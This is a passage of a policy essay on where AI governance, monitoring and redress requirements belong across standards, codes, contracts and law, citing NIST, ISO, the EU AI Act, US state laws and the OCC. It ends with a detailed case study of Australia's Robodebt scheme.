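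Contracts between employers and developers can require the employer to keep each application, its score and the model version, so that the developer can reproduce faults. The employer would also pass on complaints that suggest a fault in the tool, without names where possible. The developer would investigate by a fixed date, tell the employer what it found and warn its other customers. NIST's suggestions for managing third-party systems already include processes for reporting risks and biases in what suppliers provide, but they do not include deadlines or a duty to reopen past decisions.

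In its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), the research institute Data & Society asked that people harmed by deployed systems have paths to redress. It acknowledged that NIST can't alter contracts, but thought NIST could "template the relationships" that support audits. NIST could do the same for complaints by publishing model contract clauses. Small employers have little bargaining power with large vendors, but they could ask for these clauses.

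Employers should pool complaints for the same reason they should pool outcomes. If fifty employers each receive 95 complaints, including three about career gaps, any one employer could easily dismiss its three, but a developer receiving the pooled complaints would see 150. If the developer confirmed the fault and each employer had wrongly rejected 300 people, the accountant's appeal could lead employers to reopen 15,000 cases. The developer should probably pay for much of that work if the fault was in its model, but an employer that had ignored its own complaints should pay a larger share.

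## Which requirements belong in a standard and which in law

A voluntary standard can recommend that fifty employers reopen 15,000 rejected applications, but only a law or a contract can make them do it. Even so, not every organisational requirement should become law, because a legislature would struggle to specify how a software developer should log a complaint and might take years to correct a mistake in the rule.

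### Four places for a requirement

A requirement can go in the risk management standard itself, where all its users will see it, or in a separate companion standard that covers one part of the work in more detail. It can also go in a voluntary code, such as an industry pledge or the White House Accord, or in law.

The choice depends largely on who loses if an organisation ignores the requirement. The imaginary employer wants its hiring tool to pick good staff, so clear instructions on testing may be enough. But an appeals process would cost it more than it saves, and better guidance won't change that, though a law could.

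It also matters how settled the practice is, because laws are slow to change. A committee can revise a standard in a few years, and NIST can edit a web page within a day. In its 2022 comments, ITI suggested that NIST put references to ISO's AI standards in the online Playbook, which would be easier to update than the framework.

A companion standard can also apply only to the systems that need it. ITI pointed out that many AI systems, such as those that look for defects on a factory floor, don't affect people in the way hiring software does. Defect detection doesn't need an appeals process, so NIST could keep its general framework short and put the details of redress in a companion standard for systems that help make decisions about people.

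### How medical devices divide the work

Manufacturers of medical devices already work this way. ISO 14971 covers risk management, and ISO 13485 covers the quality management system, including complaints.

Suppose a manufacturer estimates that the alarm on its insulin pump will fail once in 100,000 uses. Under ISO 14971, it estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, compares the risk with criteria it has already set, and reduces the risk where necessary. After the pump goes on sale, nurses report 12 alarm failures in 200,000 uses. Under ISO 13485, the manufacturer must record these complaints and either investigate them or write down why it didn't. It must also decide whether to notify a regulator and whether to correct the product. It then updates its risk assessment under ISO 14971. The reported failure rate is six times the original estimate, and the true rate may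 be higher because some nurses won't have reported a failure.

Besides its technical requirements, ISO 14971 requires management to provide resources and competent staff, and the manufacturer to collect information after the product goes on sale. But it does not require a quality management system, so the detailed procedures can stay in the companion.

This division works because complaints recorded under one standard feed into the risk assessment under the other, and because regulators expect manufacturers to follow both. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied a rule that incorporates ISO 13485 into its regulations. Most AI systems have no comparable regulator. If NIST moved governance and redress into a companion document, a company could ignore it and still truthfully say that it used NIST's risk framework.

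Even in medicine, the complaints procedure does more for future patients than for the person who complains. ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to investigate complaints about its devices, but an injured patient who wants compensation has to rely on the law.

### ISO's own AI documents

ISO and IEC cover AI in several documents too. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the management system. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how a system could affect individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 38507 advises boards and other governing bodies on their responsibilities when their organisation uses AI. Of these four, a company can be certified only to ISO/IEC 42001, because the others contain guidance rather than requirements.

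ITI urged NIST to align its framework with ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 38507, among others. It gave an example of how NIST's Map, Measure and Manage functions could correspond to parts of ISO/IEC 23894, but left out Govern, which makes sense if governance has its own document. A company that used the whole ISO set would have guidance on risk and governance without needing one text for both.

An employer would still have little guidance on appeals. ISO/IEC 42005 can help it predict that its tool will wrongly reject carers, but the standard covers assessing effects on people, not settling their complaints. The obvious missing standard is a version of ISO 10002, the guideline on customer complaints, for people who are subject to an organisation's AI decisions but aren't its customers.

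### How the EU AI Act divides them

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements on most of these subjects and leaves one to voluntary codes. The table shows the dates for a hiring tool, which the Act treats as "high-risk". The Act calls the developer a "provider".

| Subject | Article | Who has the duty | Formal start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Quality management | 17 | Developer | 2 December 2027 |
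| Telling people that the system is used on them | 26 | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring after release | 72 | Developer | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting serious incidents | 73 | Developer | 2 August 2026 |
| Complaints to a regulator | 85 | Regulator receives them | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of a decision | 86 | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Diverse development teams | 95 | Nobody (voluntary codes) | 2 August 2026 |

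The Act defines risk management more narrowly than NIST does. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by providing technical information. Article 17 requires the developer to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff and includes procedures for monitoring and for reporting incidents. The EU therefore has the kind of narrow risk management provision ITI might have liked in 2021, but it also made governance compulsory.

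Under Article 73, a developer normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count.

The Act does less for redress. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act. For certain decisions, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article would make the employer reconsider the accountant's application. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The employer's 9,500 rejections would probably qualify, because no human looks at the applications its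 tool rejects. If a recruiter glanced at each one, the employer could argue that the GDPR right no longer applied.

### Why the EU's dates moved

The Act leaves much of its detail to standards. When a developer follows a "harmonised" European standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European committees have been drafting separate standards for risk management (prEN 18228) and quality management (prEN 18286). ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit because its risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

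In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, citing delays in both the standards and the appointment of national authorities. The rules for hiring tools were postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Many of the technical standards and guidelines were still in development when the change took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

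The European Commission originally proposed that the rules for systems such as hiring tools start six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The final text has fixed dates, which seems wiser because the original proposal would have given companies that disliked the law a reason to slow down the committees writing its standards.

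The postponement delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The right to an explanation is in a later chapter, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in one of the delayed sections, so the accountant probably could not use the right before December 2027.

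A developer that puts a model of hiring tool on the market before the new date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A developer that knows its tool penalises career gaps might then have a reason not to fix it, because all the obligations would apply if the fix counted as a significant change. Lawmakers could have avoided this by exempting changes that only correct a fault.

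The same regulation also softened several organisational requirements:

- Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, with no specific level to reach.
- The Commission will publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans by September 2027, instead of a compulsory one.
- All small and medium-sized developers of high-risk systems can use a simplified quality management system, an option the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms.

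The last change is a sensible response to the burden on small firms. But together the changes show that a requirement can be weakened even when it is in law. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate now arguably has a stricter duty on staff competence under the voluntary standard than under the Act.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Legislatures can also give a voluntary standard legal force through a safe harbour, which protects an organisation from liability or penalties if it follows the standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, contains one. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. If it discovers the violation through testing or feedback, it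 has a defence even without following a framework.

The Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. If NIST revises the profile along with the framework, the White House's instruction to remove certain subjects could change a legal defence in Texas without a vote there.

The Texas law would do little for the accountant in any case. It bans using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully against protected groups, and a disparate effect alone is not enough to prove intent. An unintended penalty for career gaps would probably not violate it.

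Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to run a risk management programme, with the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. A company that found and corrected a violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with one of those documents or an equivalent. But the statute itself required notice, reasons for an adverse decision, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible, so these requirements did not depend on which framework a company chose.

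That is a better design than the Texas one because the people affected don't depend on a framework for their basic protections. Colorado's legislature later postponed the act from February to June 2026 to allow further changes. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of how to draft such a law, but not as a guide to Colorado employers' current duties to applicants.

### Contracts, government agencies and courts

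Customers can make a framework binding by contract. If the employer's contract requires the developer to follow the NIST AI RMF, the employer can sue when the developer doesn't. The accountant usually can't sue, not being a party to the contract. Because the framework's outcomes are optional, the contract should name the ones the employer wants, such as Measure 3.3 on appeals.

Governments can impose the same kind of requirement on themselves. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices. They had to monitor these systems for poor performance and harm, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.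 An agency that couldn't comply had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

This is a much firmer commitment to redress than anything in NIST's framework, and it came from an administration that generally opposes AI regulation. But M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that had lasted barely a year, and it dropped that memorandum's separate duty to notify people harmed by an AI decision. The White House can withdraw or replace a memorandum at any time, while removing a right enacted by Congress would take another act of Congress.

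Courts can use standards as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept an industry's habits as good enough. The classic US case concerns two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm in 1928. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. A federal appeals court still held in 1932 that the tugs were unseaworthy. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow every common practice in AI and still be negligent if a cheap and obvious precaution would have prevented an injury.

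If a respected standard includes a precaution, however, a company that skipped it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to take that precaution. This gives voluntary provisions some force even without a safe harbour, and may explain why trade associations care about their wording. But negligence law deals mainly with injuries and damage to property, so an applicant who was denied an interview would more likely need discrimination or employment law.

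### What bank examiners look for

Banks have the most experience with guidance that is voluntary only in name. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. It has 16 components, including one each for governance, performance monitoring and internal audit, but none is devoted to complaints or appeals.

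The closest item to redress in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) is "customer remediation", which a bank's internal reports may include. Managers would learn from this how many customers the bank had compensated, but it would not give customers a way to request compensation.

The omission matters less in lending than it would in hiring. US lenders already must give rejected applicants specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the framework notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. Where the law already covers notice and reasons, a risk framework can reasonably focus on whether the bank is able to provide them.

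The framework also sensibly lets examiners decide how much control a system needs based on its potential consequences and how independently it acts, rather than its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and nothing in it creates an enforceable standard. But Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. American Banker's opinion column *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the GAO found earlier guidance on banks' models to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, regardless of what regulators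 called it. The column predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they monitor and challenge their AI.

But examiners now have less room to press banks on organisational matters. In August, the OCC (2026) told them to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. If an examiner found that nobody at a bank read complaints about its AI, they might struggle to formally criticise the bank unless it had broken a law or stood to lose a lot of money. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the new limits because of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

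The OCC has a fair reason for its policy, since examiners can waste time on missing signatures while a bank runs out of money. But under this policy, "risk" in bank supervision is again mostly risk to the organisation.

### What a safe harbour pays for

The scope of a standard matters much more once a safe harbour depends on it. Suppose a state gives a legal defence to any employer whose hiring tool passes a purely technical standard. The imaginary employer's tool passes because the standard doesn't include a test for career gaps, so the state excuses an organisational failure. If the defence cuts the chance of a successful claim from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the employer's expected loss falls from $20,000 to $5,000, and it has even less reason to read complaints or review rejections.

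A broad standard with vague wording has a different problem, which is that an employer can meet it on paper without changing what it does. Suppose the safe harbour requires "appropriate governance" and "a process for feedback", and a consultant charges $10,000 for template policies that satisfy both. The templates save the employer $15,000 in expected losses, so they are worth buying even if nobody looks at them again and the 300 applicants still don't get their interviews.

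Technical requirements can be vague as well. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a paper from an audit firm, argues that the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 give auditors little guidance on how to measure qualities such as "fairness" and "accuracy". Its example is a model that leaks personal information, a risk it identifies in seven outside frameworks. In published tests of an early version of GPT-4, the model disclosed e-mail addresses from its context in 0 per cent of trials when testers gave it no example of such a leak, 51 per cent with one example and 84 per cent with three. A company that wanted a clean report could run only the test with no examples.

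The firm's method grades a system by its worst result, so an average of 45 per cent doesn't hide the 84 per cent. But the firm sells audits and keeps most of its thresholds private, so outsiders can fully check the method only on the published examples. A legislature shouldn't tie a safe harbour to a standard if only paying clients can see the pass mark.

Precise wording would help with organisational provisions too. "Answer 95 per cent of appeals within 30 days, and reopen similar cases when an appeal reveals a fault" is harder to satisfy with a template than "maintain a feedback process". A company could still answer every appeal with a quick refusal, so the standard would also need an independent check on a sample of decisions.

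The most useful change would be to separate punishment from correction. A company that made a mistake despite following a good standard may deserve protection from a fine, but it should still correct the mistake. A safe harbour could therefore protect the employer from penalties only after it had reconsidered the 300 applications. This would give the applicants a remedy and preserve the employer's incentive to look for faults, because finding one would no longer expose it to a large fine.

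### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

The more legal force a standard has, the more it matters who wrote it. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence on EU policy, examined 143 members of the European committee on AI standards. It found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies.

This figure measures attendance rather than influence, and some consultants on the committee may work for public bodies. A better study would trace proposed changes through successive drafts to see whose survived. Companies also know how their systems work, and a committee without them might write rules that nobody could follow. Still, the pattern resembles the list of submissions to NIST, where groups representing affected people were also rare.

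Cost is probably a large part of the reason. An expert who gives a committee ten hours a month for three years contributes 360 hours, worth $36,000 at $100 an hour, before any travel. A large developer can treat this as an ordinary business expense and may recover it through a single favourable clause. A carers' charity would have to take the money from its other work, and most of the people who benefited would never hear about it. Commenting on a NIST draft takes a few days and is free, which is an advantage of NIST's process, even if few such groups have used it.

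The EU partly funds a few organisations to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in standards work, but only national standards bodies can vote on the final standard. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed more funding for civil society groups and a central hub to help them take part. These reforms would help with technical arguments, but they would not settle who has the authority to decide what an employer owes a job applicant, which is a good reason to leave that decision to legislatures.

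Access to the finished text is a simpler problem. NIST publishes its framework for free, while ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001 for about 200 Swiss francs. A company seeking certification can easily afford that, but a job applicant who wanted to check whether an employer had broken the standard it follows would also have to pay, and would need to buy several more documents to read the whole set.

ISO and its national members depend on selling standards to fund their work, so free access would require other funding. The argument for charging is much weaker when a standard has legal effects. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the toy safety standards in dispute. A legislature that creates a safe harbour could follow the same principle and refer only to standards that anyone can read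 for free. It could pay the standards body for the right to publish them, which would cost very little compared with enforcing the law.

### Where each requirement could go

The table gives one reasonable division. It assumes a system that makes or supports decisions about people, such as the hiring tool.

| Kind | Risk standard | Companion standard | Voluntary code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A named person who can stop the system | Detailed roles, escalation and internal audit | Board committees on AI | Protection for whistleblowers |
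| Team | Testers who are independent of the developers | Methods for involving people with experience of the setting | Demographic make-up of teams | Existing discrimination law |
| Monitoring | A plan with thresholds and results by group | Sampling methods and data sharing | Sharing of near-misses | Reports of serious incidents |
| Redress | A complaints channel that feeds into the risk assessment | Time limits, independent review and reopening of similar cases | A promise to follow an outside reviewer's decisions | Notice, reasons, human review and compensation |

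The risk standard contains only what an organisation needs to find risks and act on them. If complaints don't reach the people assessing a system, their assessment lacks evidence, so at least a complaints channel belongs in the standard, even if a companion standard covers everything else. The voluntary codes contain ideas that have weak evidence or would suit only some organisations. If a practice in a code turns out to work, a later edition of the standard can include it.

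Legal requirements matter most for redress, because an employer saves money by leaving it out. Notice should come first, because the other rights depend on it.

Many places don't have such a law and may not get one soon. In those places, the risk standard should also include the companion's provisions on redress, with "shall" wherever an auditor could check the result. The FDA's use of ISO 13485 shows that a regulator can later turn a well-drafted voluntary standard into law without starting again.

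## One failure traced through the requirements

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayment from people who had received welfare benefits. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These figures come from Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, which approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme.

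Robodebt automated a fixed formula that officials had chosen and did not use machine learning, so an AI risk standard might not have covered it. The director of an Australian AI research centre, quoted in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), called it "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". The case is useful because a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), documented the organisation from the inside. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to its announcement of the report.

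In 2021, with far less evidence, Murphy saw little sign that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission's documents later showed that several officials had known of serious legal doubts from the start. Many other failures that look like honest mistakes might look different after a similar search. But governments set up royal commissions for scandals, so a case this well documented probably involves worse conduct than usual, and it can't show how often organisations ignore what they know.

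### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but Robodebt used tax records of income over longer periods. It typically divided a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared that average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government treated them as overpaid and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

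Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the second half. The benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These figures are invented.) The worker correctly reports no earnings for 13 fortnights and receives $7,800.

The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would lose half of $900, or $450, and be entitled to only $150. The formula therefore produces a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although the worker owes nothing.

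Someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight would have the same $26,000 on record, and the average would be right for that person. Better programming could not have fixed the problem, because the annual total doesn't show when people earned the money. The department needed payslips or other evidence of that. Before Robodebt, staff had used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that it would be reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the Royal Commission's findings.

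Irregular earnings were common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### What each requirement could have found

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind them. The table matches each kind of requirement with the earliest strong evidence in the Royal Commission's account.

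| Requirement | Evidence | When | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | 2014 | Human Services |
| Governance | Legal advice that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Late 2014 | Social Services, then Human Services by January 2015 |
| Team | A compliance officer's warnings about the process | Early 2016 | Managers at Human Services, and its head by January 2017 |
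| Monitoring | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot did not respond | Mid-2015 | Human Services |
| Redress | A tribunal decision that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt | March 2017 | Human Services' appeals branch, and its chief counsel by May 2017 |

The accuracy test and the legal advice came early enough to prevent every false debt. The tribunal decision came 20 months after the scheme began.

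The 95 per cent figure includes debts that were wrong by only a few dollars, and it doesn't show how many of the errors favoured the government. Even so, a pass mark set in advance should have ended the proposal, unless somebody was prepared to defend a method that nearly always gave the wrong amount.

The type of test also mattered. A test of whether the software divided by 26 correctly would have found nothing wrong. Human Services discovered that the method was inaccurate by comparing averaged debts with manually calculated ones, and it didn't need a governance provision to do this. A purely technical standard could therefore have identified the central fault in Robodebt, but the department already knew about it.

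### Legal advice and the power to refuse

Robodebt had plenty of executives responsible for it, so a requirement to name one would have achieved little. It matters more what the people who could refuse the proposal knew about it.

Lawyers at Social Services advised in late 2014 that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015, Social Services told Human Services about its objections. In response, Human Services removed the references to averaging from its brief to ministers, although the version the social services minister signed in February still said the law would need to change. By March, that warning was gone too. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and said the way the government assessed income would not change.

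The committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015. It was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), so ministers would have had to be very attentive to notice what was missing. The commission found that a general manager at Human Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the submission.

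Govern 1.1 in NIST's framework calls for organisations to understand, manage and document their legal requirements. Social Services had understood and documented them, but the document didn't reach the people making the decision. The Royal Commission was more specific, recommending that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet with the proposal. An official could still leave the advice out, but would then be breaking a clear rule rather than just wording the proposal tactfully.

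A deadline for finalising legal advice would also have helped. In August 2018, Social Services received a draft opinion on averaging from the law firm Clayton Utz. It paid the bill but never had the draft finalised. The Royal Commission recommended that officials finalise such drafts within three months or record their reasons for not doing so. Under that rule, an official would have had to do one or the other by mid-November 2018, a year before averaging stopped.

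Outside review did even worse. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in early 2017, and the Royal Commission concluded that the department's head decided not to take delivery of a nearly finished, critical report. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the scheme complied with the law, and the government used it to answer critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had also engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission referred to it.

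An auditor who relies on documents from the organisation can be deceived in the same way. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for departments to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, but a voluntary standard could not create such a duty.

### Front-line staff and lawyers

The idea for Robodebt came from a compliance branch at Human Services. In June 2014, the branch wrote that legislation was no barrier because a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. The section allowed it only in specific circumstances, which didn't apply. The two officials most involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful.

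A social security lawyer on the team could have corrected the mistake in June instead of late in the year, but that would probably have helped only a little. The Royal Commission concluded that both officials received Social Services' objections in January 2015, and the proposal still went ahead.

Front-line staff might have made more difference if managers had consulted them before the launch. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016, Taylor told a supervisor and an internal help desk, then two senior managers, and in January 2017 emailed the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with these concerns. It recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with front-line staff while a programme is still being designed, when an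 objection is easier to act on and embarrasses fewer people.

Robodebt is weak evidence for elaborate rules about team composition, though, because the fault was easy to see. As the Royal Commission put it, "It did not take a genius" to realise that averaging was likely to be wrong for people without a steady income. An engineer who had once worked for only part of a year might have noticed it, as might a carer, a lawyer or a former casual worker.

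### A success rate made of silence

Human Services tried out the process on 2,600 people in mid-2015. Sixty per cent didn't respond, far more than officials had assumed in the budget. Staff drafted a brief about the results for the head of the department, but a general manager stopped it. A monitoring plan with a threshold would have helped, particularly if it had specified who must receive the results.

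The department later published misleading figures. It reported that about 80 per cent of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. Neither figure measured how many debts were wrong, because a person who didn't reply could end up with a debt whether or not they owed anything.

Suppose Human Services had written to 100 people who owed nothing, and 40 had proved it while 60 had not replied. The department would have recorded 60 debts and a success rate of 60 per cent, even though its process had been wrong every time.

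A count of debts that the department later reduced or cancelled would have been useful, but it would mostly have covered people who contested their debts. The best measure was the one from 2014, and staff could have kept using it by recalculating a random sample of debts by hand, with payslips from employers where necessary. With an error rate near 95 per cent, 20 cases would have been plenty to reveal the problem.

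Some people died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that the deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases, but did not lead either department to examine the scheme as a whole. A standard can require both kinds of review after a serious incident. Anyone properly reviewing the scheme would quickly have found the 2014 test and the legal advice.

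### More than 400 decisions against the method

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body whose decision in each case bound the department. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney concluded that averaging was unlawful because it provided too little evidence of a debt. This was the first of his five such decisions, according to a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

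According to the same Department of Social Services statement, the Royal Commission found 424 cases in which the tribunal said it was wrong to use averaging for some or all of a debt. The Canberra Times reported that Human Services did not appeal Carney's decisions or similar later ones, and kept using the method on everyone else. If the department thought the tribunal had misread the law, an appeal was the obvious way to get a clear answer, but it would also have made the cases public, while first-level decisions were normally unpublished.

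The head of the appeals branch had not read the March decision, and told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily (2023). That is about 33 per person, or one every 11 days. The staff had other work, but the branch only needed to pick out the decisions that questioned the method. The branch's summary of Robodebt cases included the March decision, and the chief counsel had that summary by May 2017.

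Appeals worked for many of the people who brought them but did not lead to corrections for others. Four hundred successful cases amount to about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. The Royal Commission recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and alerting senior officials to them. A standard for companies could easily include an equivalent rule.

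Compensation took much longer. The 2021 settlement paid A$112 million. The Royal Commission's documents then gave claimants grounds to allege that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Justice Beach (2026) approved the new agreement in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Up to A$475 million of the additional money is for compensation, including for some bereaved relatives. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, and the last of those payments may not arrive until July 2028.

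The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Missing information and ignored information

Very little of the important information was missing altogether. The main gap was how many false debts there were among people who never replied. A standard can help fairly directly with this kind of gap by requiring the organisation to take a sample and publish the result.

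More often, somebody knew about a problem but the person who could act on it didn't know about it. The Cabinet committee didn't see the legal advice. A new head of Human Services, who arrived in late 2017, asked the chief counsel more than once whether the scheme was lawful and was confidently told that it was. Rules about who must see which documents, and by when, help here, though they work better against delay and awkwardness than against deliberate deception.

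A standard can do least when the people in charge carry on despite being warned. The Royal Commission thought that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, about a third of the way through the scheme. The government changed parts of the process but defended the rest and kept the scheme running.

Pressure from a lawsuit eventually stopped the averaging. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019. In March, government lawyers advised that Masterton had a good chance of winning, and that the department should consider asking the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, about the whole scheme. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived in September, and the minister heard about it five weeks later. Averaging ended in November, nine months after Masterton sued and after about five years of failed internal warnings. Even when sued,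 Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt and tried to avoid a ruling on the method.

### Would the department have followed a standard?

Experts in automation and law told the Royal Commission that criteria for trustworthy automated systems could have prevented the harm if applied to Robodebt, according to a submission from the UNSW Allens Hub (2023). This is probably true, but it depends on the departments applying the criteria. They went ahead with Robodebt despite a binding law and their own lawyers' advice about it, and there is no particular reason to think an optional document would have had more influence.

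A standard might still have helped the officials who were trying to do the right thing. An assistant director at Social Services had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017 and asked to get outside legal advice, but superiors initially refused. A rule in the standard would have given the official a stronger case and required the superiors to explain their refusal in writing.

Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was, because a reader now knows which few of the 958,000 documents mattered, while officials at the time were dealing with them among everything else. Nobody can rerun 2015 with a different standard to find out which single requirement would have been enough.

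Unlike the government, a private company could not take money from people's tax refunds, and its customers could often go elsewhere. But people who complained about Robodebt had a tribunal, an ombudsman and eventually a royal commission, while a job applicant rejected by software may have none of these. A lawyer could see what was wrong with Robodebt's formula from a short description, but nobody could find a penalty for career gaps in a machine learning model that way. Testing would therefore matter more, and lawyers alone would find fewer faults.

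The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations outright or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that departments had since put into practice the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The government initially promised only to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.
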